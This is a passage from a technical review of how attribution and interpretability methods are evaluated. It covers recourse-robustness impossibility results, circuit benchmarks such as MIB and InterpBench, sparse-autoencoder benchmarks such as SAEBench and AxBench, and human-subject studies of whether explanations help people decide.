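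The theorem means that a universal ranking can't count completeness as evidence that a method answers local questions. Some toolkits score completeness as a merit, so a method could gain points for a property that doesn't help an applicant work out what to change. A benchmark can still show that SHAP beats another method on one question and a fixed set of trained networks. The theorem also doesn't affect a user who wants to divide the difference from a reference among the features, because completeness is part of that task.

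### Useful advice can't always change smoothly

People also use explanations to find out how to change a decision, which researchers call recourse. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) examines whether an attribution method can always offer recourse and also be robust, meaning that similar people get similar advice.

They call a method recourse sensitive if its attribution vector always points towards a useful change. Let T(x) be the set of inputs that a person starting at *x* can reach and that give a good enough result. Whenever T(x) isn't empty, the attribution vector must satisfy:

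φ(x) = α(y − x) for some y in T(x) and some α > 0

If no useful change is within reach, any attribution is acceptable. A method is robust if φ is continuous, meaning it never jumps as the input changes.

The theorem states that there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust. It assumes that the user's benefit depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, that the user has something to gain, and that the inputs cover a wide enough range.

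Their example comes from van Erven's trouble getting a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. Suppose an automatic check accepts a portrait if the person is at least 30 points lighter or darker than the background, and the user can change this difference by up to 40 points.

- If the person is 20 points lighter than the background, only lightening the person works.
- If the person is 20 points darker, only darkening the person works.
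- If the difference is 10 points or less, either change works.

Suppose a positive attribution means "lighten" and a negative one means "darken". The attribution must be positive for the first portrait and negative for the second. If it changes continuously from one to the other, it must be zero for some portrait in between. Every portrait in between could pass with the right change, but the owner of this one can't tell from an attribution of zero whether to lighten or darken it.

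Earlier, stability and faithfulness conflicted because the model's score jumped at 38.0 °C. Here the contrast changes smoothly, and the two conflict because people on either side need opposite advice.

The conflict also depends on what the user can do. If the user could change the difference by only 20 points, no portrait within 10 points of the background could pass, so the attribution could be zero in the middle without failing any user. More generally, Fokkema and colleagues prove that for changes to a single feature, a method can have both properties only if a gap separates the inputs where it advises an increase from those where it advises a decrease.

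LIME, SHAP and three gradient-based methods were tested on simple grey portraits. The gradient-based methods and one version of LIME pointed towards a useful change for one rejected portrait, but none of the methods did so for another.

Counterfactual explanations that pick the nearest acceptable input always offer recourse, so on a model like this one they can't be robust. A person one point lighter than the background and a person one point darker get opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse should take priority when the aim is to help someone change a decision.

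Therefore, a method can't be expected to get full marks on every model if a benchmark scores both properties. It may still come close on average. If rejected portraits are spread evenly over the 60-point range and a stability test checks one point either way, only about 1 in 30 will be close enough to the jump for the test to detect it.

The conflict does not arise if the straight line between any two accepted inputs contains only accepted inputs. The direction to the nearest accepted input is then both useful and robust. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few complex ones do. Another solution is to report several options, such as "lighten the person or darken the person". The advice can then change more gradually, with one option disappearing while the other remains. But a benchmark that takes only one attribution vector per input cannot score such an answer.

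### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) makes the role of the model class more explicit. It defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. By this definition, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. The plain gradient did better than SHAP in some of Bilodeau and colleagues' tables, but it can also be uninformative. The paper also derives conditions under which explanations become informative, so an auditor who knows something about the model's structure may learn more from the same attribution vector than one who doesn't.

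Sarpong and Commey argue from the earlier theorems that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. But they wrongly describe Bilodeau and colleagues' result as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's conditions, completeness and linearity, but these properties don't guarantee an answer to the user's question.

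*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns stability across models instead of inputs. It proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties, and doesn't refer to the sum of the attributions. If cough and fever always occur together, one trained model may rely on cough and another on fever, with equal accuracy. A ranking that stays the same for both models and puts one symptom first must be wrong about one of the models. The core proof is four lines long, and the researchers checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

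The proposed solution is to average attributions over many trained models. In the example, cough and fever would then receive roughly equal credit, which describes the models as a group fairly well. But a patient's score comes from one model, and if that model uses only cough, the average would still give fever about half of the credit.

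## Benchmarks for methods that look inside a model

Attribution methods can also divide credit among the internal parts of a model. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, which now has its own benchmarks. An activation is the list of numbers that one part of a network produces for a given input. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out a particular task. A causal intervention changes an activation while the model runs to see how the output responds. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

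### How MIB scores a circuit

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has two tracks. One compares methods for finding the circuit that carries out a task. The other compares methods for finding where a model represents an intermediate quantity, such as the carried digit in a sum.

MIB uses four language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Both tracks have four tasks: choosing the right name to finish a sentence, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. In the name task, a prompt might mention Anna and Paul and then end with "Paul gave the keys to", so the next word should be "Anna".

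To score a circuit, the evaluator leaves it in place and replaces the activations outside it with those from a counterfactual prompt, which has a different right answer. Exchanging the two names, for instance, makes "Paul" correct. The circuit's faithfulness is:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here *m* is the raw score of the original answer minus that of the counterfactual answer. *N* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. Suppose the full model scores "Anna" 4 points above "Paul", and replacing every component puts "Paul" 4 points above "Anna". A circuit that scores "Anna" 2 points above "Paul" has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. One that scores "Anna" 6 points above "Paul" has a faithfulness of 1.25, probably because it leaves out components that lower the score of "Anna" relative to "Paul".

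Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had used faithfulness for two different goals, so they defined two metrics:

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) = area under f as the circuit grows

CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) = area between f and 1 as the circuit grows

A high CPR and a low CMD are both good. The circuit with a faithfulness of 1.25 improves CPR but worsens CMD, because it does the task better than the model it is meant to explain. CMD is therefore closer than CPR to faithfulness as defined for input features.

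The evaluator measures *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and joins the points with straight lines. This avoids choosing one size, but it gives large circuits most of the weight. Half the area comes from circuits with more than half the connections. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% and everything from 5% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.03, as good as many leading scores. Yet people usually want small circuits because they are easier to understand.

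### Which methods find the best circuits

The leading methods resemble those used for input attribution. Activation patching replaces one connection's activation at a time and records the change in output, so it is occlusion with a counterfactual reference value. Attribution patching estimates the same changes from gradients, which is much faster. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) improves the estimate by using gradients from several steps. Its "inputs" version, which varies the model's input, had the best average results on both metrics.

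Exact patching did not always beat the estimates. On the name task, its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2, the best result, but 0.49 for Qwen, where EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. They also note that the effects of single replacements may not predict the effect of many together. The Cough OR Fever model has this problem, since removing either symptom alone does not change its output.

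*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later competition on MIB, in which three teams entered eight circuit methods. The table shows the November 2025 standings on the three model-task combinations that both leading entries covered. The organisers planned to keep the leaderboard open, so newer entries may have changed the order.

| Method | GPT-2, names: CMD / CPR | Qwen, names: CMD / CPR | Qwen, multiple choice: CMD / CPR |
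|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Stable edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of four methods and has results for only the three combinations in the table. Stable edge selection repeats the scoring on resampled data and drops connections whose effect switches between positive and negative. It was strong on CMD overall but did worse than EAP-IG-inputs on Llama's multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.45 against 0.14, though that test set has only 50 questions. Neither entry is clearly best across the benchmark.

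The two numbers in each cell can't describe the same circuits. A CPR of 1.85 means faithfulness averaged 1.85, so CMD for the same circuits would be at least 0.85, but the table shows 0.03. Each method presumably selected helpful connections for CPR and influential ones of either sign for CMD. Someone who picks a method from the leaderboard still has to decide which kind of circuit they want.

Methods that look inside a model are also hard to compare. To compare whole components with single connections, MIB counts each component as all of its outgoing connections. Methods that select whole components score poorly under this rule, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to the many connections each component adds.

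### Replacement activations and planted circuits

Replacing activations with those from another prompt is more realistic than blacking out pixels, because the model does produce each of these activations. But the circuit then runs on a mixture of activations from two prompts, which doesn't occur in normal use. The counterfactual prompt also determines what the circuit has to explain. This is why the model predicts Anna rather than Paul if the prompt swaps the two names, and why it predicts Anna rather than a name that isn't in the original prompt if a random name is used.

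MIB's scores favour methods that replace activations the same way the benchmark does. On the name task in GPT-2, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it used counterfactual activations and 0.29 when it used average ones. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the evaluation also uses counterfactual activations. The same mismatch of reference values lowers scores for input attribution.

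A network with a planted circuit offers a more independent check. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 of them. For 85, they started with a simple program and used a tool called Tracr to convert it into a transformer. Such transformers are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so the team trained more ordinary ones to copy them. During training they swapped activations between inputs and penalised the new network in two cases:

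- A swap inside the planned circuit had a different effect from the same swap in the original.
- A swap outside the planned circuit changed the output.

The second penalty stops the network from doing part of the task elsewhere. In tests on 16 of the networks, a search method called ACDC clearly beat one that learns which components to keep. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, while attribution patching without the extra steps did poorly. These networks are small and perform one task each, so a method that works on them may not work on a large language model.

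Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network for MIB's name task. They measured how often a method scored a connection inside the planted circuit above one outside it, where chance is 0.5. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81, EAP-IG-inputs 0.71, and exact patching 0.28. Attribution patching scored 0.78 with average activations and 0.73 with counterfactual ones, the reverse of their order on GPT-2. These results suggest that a method can rank first on faithfulness without being the best at recovering the mechanism, though one network is too little evidence to overturn MIB's ranking.

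In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested that possibility directly. They took circuits from earlier research and from InterpBench and swapped some of their parts for others to make many candidates of equal size. They scored each candidate's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They also checked how often each candidate gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts (or, in one task, a correct answer).

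The circuit that did worse on the new prompts sometimes had the better faithfulness score. In four tasks with ordinary pretrained models, this happened in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and in 18.6% to 53.4% when the replacements were zeros. The team also compared circuits found by four existing search methods. With replacement activations from other prompts, it happened in 13.2% to 24.4% of those pairs.

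The check on new prompts also tests the mechanism only indirectly, since it too runs the circuit with activations from other prompts. Some of the reversals may reflect a disagreement between two imperfect tests. The InterpBench results are stronger evidence because the planted circuit is known. When activations were replaced with zeros, faithfulness ranked the wrong circuit higher in up to 77.2% of the pairs that included the planted circuit, depending on the task. With activations from other prompts, it did so in at most 9.3%. This supports MIB's decision not to use zeros.

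Geng and colleagues also restored some of the full model's activations in 100 persistent reversals, and this corrected the preference in 96. They had selected these cases, so 96% is not a general rate, but the result suggests that the replacements contributed to the errors.

Two papers from July 2026 also warn against relying on a single score. *CircuitKIT* evaluates each circuit in six ways because changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of methods. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* cites evidence that circuits that share many parts can still differ in faithfulness.

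### Finding where a model represents a variable

MIB's other track starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm a model uses. For 17 + 25, the hypothesis might be that the model carries a 1 and adds it to the tens. The evaluator runs the model on 30 + 47, which has no carry, and copies the part of the activation that supposedly represents the carry from that run into the run on 17 + 25. If the hypothesis is right and that part does represent the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. For most tasks, the score is the percentage of such swaps after which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

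This is stronger evidence than most tests of input attribution provide, because a swap predicts a specific new answer, and a model that was merely disrupted would rarely produce 32 by accident. A deletion test predicts only that the output will fall, which can also happen because the input has become unusual.

The methods differ in how they divide an activation into parts. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions in the activation that maximise the benchmark's score. Other methods take existing units, such as individual neurons or SAE features, and learn which to swap. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation. The table gives results for Gemma-2 on the easier science questions, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

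| Method | The answer itself | The position of the answer in the list |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88% (94%) | 76% (88%) |
| Selected neurons | 82% (99%) | 63% (80%) |
| Selected SAE features | 70% (89%) | 54% (70%) |
| Whole activation | 63% (100%) | 43% (74%) |

DAS was best on average across most of the benchmark, and SAE features generally did no better than neurons. But the ranking depends on how the evaluator combines scores across layers. For the answer itself, DAS had the highest average, but copying the whole activation had the best score at a single layer. Copying everything easily carries the answer across, but it reveals little about where in the activation the answer is.

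Scores also depend on the hypothesis being tested. On the carry task, DAS averaged 54% for Llama and 31% for Gemma, and Gemma's results were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a carry variable. A low score can therefore mean that the method failed to find the variable or that the model doesn't have one. In the 2025 competition, one team improved on the earlier results with more flexible, non-linear ways of dividing activations. These may reveal variables that simpler methods miss, but a flexible enough mapping could also do some of the computation itself.

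### SAEBench and its 2026 audit

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder by minimising two quantities together:

training loss = reconstruction error + λ × total size of the active features

The constant λ sets how strongly training favours using few features. Researchers usually compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs that do well on this proxy are also more useful. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models and evaluated them on eight measures.

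| Measure | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces an activation with its reconstruction and checks how well the model still predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Asks a language model to describe a feature, then to predict which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | Trains a classifier for a known concept on one or a few features |
| Feature absorption | Looks for general features, such as "starts with S", that fail on some words because other features have taken over |
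| RAVEL | Changes one fact about a city, such as its country, and checks that other facts stay the same |
| Unlearning | Suppresses features to remove knowledge of biology while keeping other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Deletes features for a misleading cue, such as gender, to correct a biased classifier of professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Deletes the features for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work |

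SAEs that reconstructed activations better didn't reliably score better on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, reconstructed activations less well than two rival designs but scored best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. On the smaller language model, their advantage on SCR disappeared.

Most of these measures are still some way from practical use. Unlearning is one of the closest, but Gemma-2 2B had enough knowledge of biology for only one of the available test sets. Simpler methods also beat SAEs on several tasks. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the measures into one score because users have different priorities and any weighting would be arbitrary.

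In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, SAEBench co-author Chanin (2026) later audited six of the benchmark's evaluations by repeating them with different random seeds, following the scores during training, and testing three kinds of measure on artificial data with known features. SCR and TPP failed several of these checks. When the evaluator deleted 500 features, both scores got worse as training went on. When the evaluator deleted 10, TPP had no correlation with how well an SAE matched the true features, and SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

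SCR's correlation with the true features was +0.65 when the evaluator deleted 10 features and −0.31 when it deleted 50. SAEBench's main results use 20, which is within the range where the correlation changes sign. Two of the five wins for Matryoshka SAEs are therefore doubtful, although the audit doesn't show that another design should have won them.

The most reliable measure was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Its score varied by only 0.2% between seeds. But similar SAEs were hard to separate even with this version. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and only seven of 34 metrics could distinguish differences between the variants from random variation. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for very different SAEs and 0.08 for these similar ones. New designs often differ only slightly from old ones,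 so the design that scores best in a single run may do so by chance.

### AxBench and the simple baselines

SAEs might still be worth using if they detected or controlled concepts better than methods that need less compute. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models. In the detection test, a method must recognise passages that express a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the steering test, it must make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated requests. Another language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the request and fluency.

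| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | – |
| Gradient×Input | 0.246 | – |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on passages without the concept from the average on passages with it. This method beat SAEs on both tests, but prompting was by far the best way to steer the model. Of the other methods in the table, ReFT-r1, which learns to detect and steer together, came closest to prompting on steering. LoReFT, a fine-tuning method that also changes activations, scored higher than ReFT-r1, at 0.741. The team invented ReFT-r1 itself, so the method should be tested independently.

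The detection scores are hard to interpret. A classifier that only counted words, without looking inside the model, scored 0.914. A language model had written the passages that express each concept, and its word choices probably revealed many of the concepts. Gradient×Input scored so far below chance that reversing its scores would give 0.754. This suggests that the problem lies more in how the benchmark combined single-word attributions into a passage score than in a lack of information in the attributions.

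Steering scores depend on how a benchmark combines its ratings. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0. An answer rated 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, while one rated 1, 1 and 1 gets 1. An ordinary average would rank the first answer higher, at 1.33 to 1. The harmonic mean makes sense for a user who needs all three qualities, since steering has failed if a fluent answer ignores the concept.

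The SAEs scored poorly partly because of the labels on their features. When Wu and colleagues used training examples to choose the feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, though steering didn't improve. They acknowledge that the automatic labels are biased towards individual words over abstract ideas. In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* challenged their conclusion, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, based on tests with AxBench ratings and Stack Exchange forums. AxBench's low steering scores are therefore evidence against the SAEs and labels it tested, but they don't settle whether SAEs in general steer poorly.

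## Whether high scores help people do a task

An automatic metric can show that an attribution vector predicts a model's output, but not that anyone makes a better decision after reading it. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted experiments with people to validate such metrics before researchers relied on them. Several teams have since run these experiments. Three compared the results directly with automatic scores and found little or no relationship, although together they mainly tested localisation scores and one faithfulness metric.

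### Deciding whether a model is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to accept or reject an image classifier's labels. Everyone saw the image, the label and the model's confidence score, and one group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest score. A fourth group saw heatmaps from a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. A fifth group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

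The classifier labeled a third of the test images correctly and another third incorrectly. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the team had altered slightly to fool it. The table shows people's average accuracy.

| Help besides the confidence score | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | **61.7%** |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
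| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | **61.7%** |
| Three similar images | **76.1%** | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on ImageNet. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation or the similar images did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence score.

Heatmaps did better when the team dropped the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, a rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People with only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. But one of the heatmap groups saw heatmaps that ignored the classifier, so some of the gain may not come from understanding the model. On dog breeds, which few lay people know well, people with heatmaps did worse than the rule's 81.1%.

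Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with three localisation scores for the Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation heatmaps. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the other combinations of method and dataset all had correlations between −0.12 and 0.07. These low correlations are weaker evidence against the localisation scores than they seem, because only about two people judged each heatmap. That made the accuracy for each image very noisy, and noise pushes correlations towards zero.

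*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 online studies with 50 people each. The studies tested Grad-CAM, which explains a model that is already trained, and three networks designed to be interpretable. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a heatmap for the model's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but no group judged predictions without an explanation, so the study can't show that the heatmaps caused the misplaced trust.

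In a second task, participants saw four heatmaps for the same bird, one for each of four possible species, and had to pick the correct species. The species' names were hidden, so they had to rely on the heatmaps. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

More faithful heatmaps might not fix this. When the model was wrong, participants could tell which species it had chosen 53.6% of the time, so the heatmaps contained information about the model. But an accurate heatmap of a mistaken prediction shows the evidence for the wrong bird and may make that bird look like the right answer.

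### Learning to predict a model

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heatmaps teach people how a model behaves. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. If the heatmaps were shown during the test, a method could score perfectly by encoding the model's answer in the picture.

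The study recruited 1,150 people online and analysed results from 723 of them, about 30 for each method in each of three scenarios. In the first, the model used the background to tell wolves from huskies. In the second, it classified leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart. In the third, it often confused two species of fox. The usefulness score is people's accuracy after training with heatmaps, divided by their accuracy after training without them, so a score of 1 means no benefit. Scores in bold are statistically significant improvements.

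| Method | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Attribution helped on the wolf task, where accuracy in the last session was 84.1% with Grad-CAM and 62.9% without heatmaps. But the ranking of the methods changed with the task. The plain gradient tied for last among the real methods on wolves and for first on leaves. Gradient×Input, which topped the Meta-Rank leaderboard, gave no significant benefit in any scenario.

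Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with faithfulness, measured by the deletion score. They found a weak relationship that may have been negative, and some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. With only six methods per scenario, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The deletion score also depends on the reference value. The result could therefore mean either that faithfulness doesn't help people or that the deletion score measures it badly.

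Their explanation for the failure on foxes is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the heatmaps for both species mark the ears, a participant still doesn't know whether the model is responding to their shape, size or colour. Usefulness did fall as the marked regions of the two classes became more alike, but the three scenarios also differed in their models and subject matter, so similarity may not be the only cause.

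### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

An explanation would be especially valuable if it revealed a fault nobody was looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which one class had a misleading cue: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes made it move more than 85% of them to the class trained with the cue.

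They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned only some participants about possible misleading cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, explanations from TCAV or influence functions, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, and influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

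| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the user doesn't know about the cue. This slightly understates the effect of SmoothGrad and TCAV, since unwarned participants who used them rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while participants with no explanation rated both the same. But the unwarned SmoothGrad and TCAV users still gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, which is neutral, so they didn't catch the fault.

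People may have struggled because the heatmaps differed little between networks. On dog photographs with a tag, the team compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. SmoothGrad scored 0.76 when the network relied on the tag and 0.73 when it ignored the tag. The plain gradient scored 0.71 and 0.76 respectively, so its heatmaps matched the tag better when the network ignored it. A clearer display would probably not have helped people see such small differences.

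Guided Backpropagation had the highest match for the faulty networks on all three datasets. A benchmark that tested only faulty networks would therefore rank it first, even though it also scored 0.81 on the dog photographs when the network ignored the tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues after all, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this ability. Even if an explanation contains evidence of such a cue, the user still has to notice it.

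### Fraud analysts doing their own job

Two experiments come much closer to real use. Both involved the same three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed online purchases that a deployed model had found hard to classify. In the first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts saw only the transaction data, then also the model's risk score, and finally also an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions.

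Half of the transactions in the sample were fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the data alone and 51.0% with the score added. Adding explanations raised their accuracy to between 56.5% and 59.7%, but the increase was not statistically significant, even at the paper's lenient 10% threshold.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They wrongly describe the earlier gain from explanations as significant, but their changes to the design are sensible. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and used 500 transactions for each condition. As controls, they added explanations that listed random features and explanations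 that listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a timestamp.

Their main measure was the share of possible revenue the merchant lost through wrong decisions. With their settings, missing a fraud cost nearly four times as much as blocking a legitimate purchase of the same value.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 |
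| Data and score | **8.9%** | 82.2% | **51.3** |
| TreeSHAP added | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| TreeInterpreter added | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 |
| LIME added | 11.6% | **83.2%** | 57.7 |
| Random features added | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 |
| Irrelevant features added | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 |

The score made the analysts faster. None of the three real explanation methods significantly reduced lost revenue compared with the score alone, and two, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, significantly slowed the analysts down. Explanations with random or irrelevant features led to about the same results as real ones. If explanation quality made no measurable difference to the decisions, no metric of it could have predicted which method would help.

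LIME had the highest accuracy but also the largest loss, though these differences may be due to chance. Accuracy is a poor measure here because someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time and catch no fraud.

The analysts felt that the explanations helped. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with LIME. In the first experiment, the same analysts had liked LIME least, probably because its explanations varied little from one purchase to the next. The questions differed between the experiments, but user ratings from the same three people could have led to opposite conclusions about LIME.

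The fixed order of the conditions is a weakness of both studies. The analysts worked with the data alone first, then with the score, and then with explanations. In the second study, TreeSHAP was the first explanation they saw and the two controls came last, so practice may partly explain why the analysts were slower with TreeSHAP. Three analysts at one company also can't represent the profession, however many purchases they review.

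### When a simplified task gives the wrong answer

Real decisions are hard to study, so researchers often ask people to predict the model's output instead, as Colin and colleagues did. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from this simplified task carry over to a decision people make themselves.

Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI classified each meal by whether fat made up more than a certain share of its nutrients, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. Some explanations showed four meals that the AI had rated as similar, and others listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the simplified task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, other participants judged the fat content themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation.

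People who predicted the AI's answer preferred and trusted the similar meals more, while people who made their own judgement preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more. Yet this second group was better at spotting the AI's errors with the similar meals. A designer who asked users of the real system which explanation they preferred would therefore have chosen the one that helped them less in spotting errors.

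Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much attention people pay to the explanation. Someone who has to predict an AI's answer must study the explanation, but someone making a decision can skim or ignore it, and people tend to avoid mental effort when they can. The fraud results fit this account, since the analysts may have become faster in the later conditions partly because they had learned to ignore the explanations.

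The experiment used a simulated AI and no attribution methods, and it covered only one kind of decision. It shows that a simplified task can mislead, but not how often. The two tasks also differed in more than attention, because only the people predicting the AI's answer knew the true fat content.

Researchers still use prediction tasks, partly because they can apply them to new kinds of explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares attributions put into words with explanations that a language model writes about itself, measuring how well each helps predict the model's behaviour on an altered input. The earlier studies didn't cover these self-explanations. But the paper measures only how predictable a model becomes, so it adds no evidence about whether explanations help people make decisions.

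### Simulated users

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose a step between automatic metrics and human studies. Their method, SimEvals, replaces the participant with a machine-learning model, which they call an agent:

1. Choose a question that a user would need to answer, such as whether the model's output would rise if one feature increased.
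2. Collect many examples of what a participant would see, including the explanation, together with the correct answers.
3. Train the agent to answer the question from this information.
4. Measure its accuracy on new examples. Repeat the process for each explanation method and compare the results.

The two loan models from the impossibility theorem give the applicant the same score and attribution, so an agent that sees only these can't tell whether a sixth account would help or hurt. If the two models are equally common, the agent will be right half the time, and a researcher can drop the method for this question without recruiting participants.

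Chen and colleagues tested SimEvals on three uses: predicting a model's output, answering what-if questions like the one above, and detecting errors in a model's training data. They compared the agents' results with earlier human studies and a new one of their own. When the agents were significantly more accurate with one explanation than with another, people showed a similar gap. Smaller differences may not appear in people, so Chen and colleagues advise researchers to ignore them.

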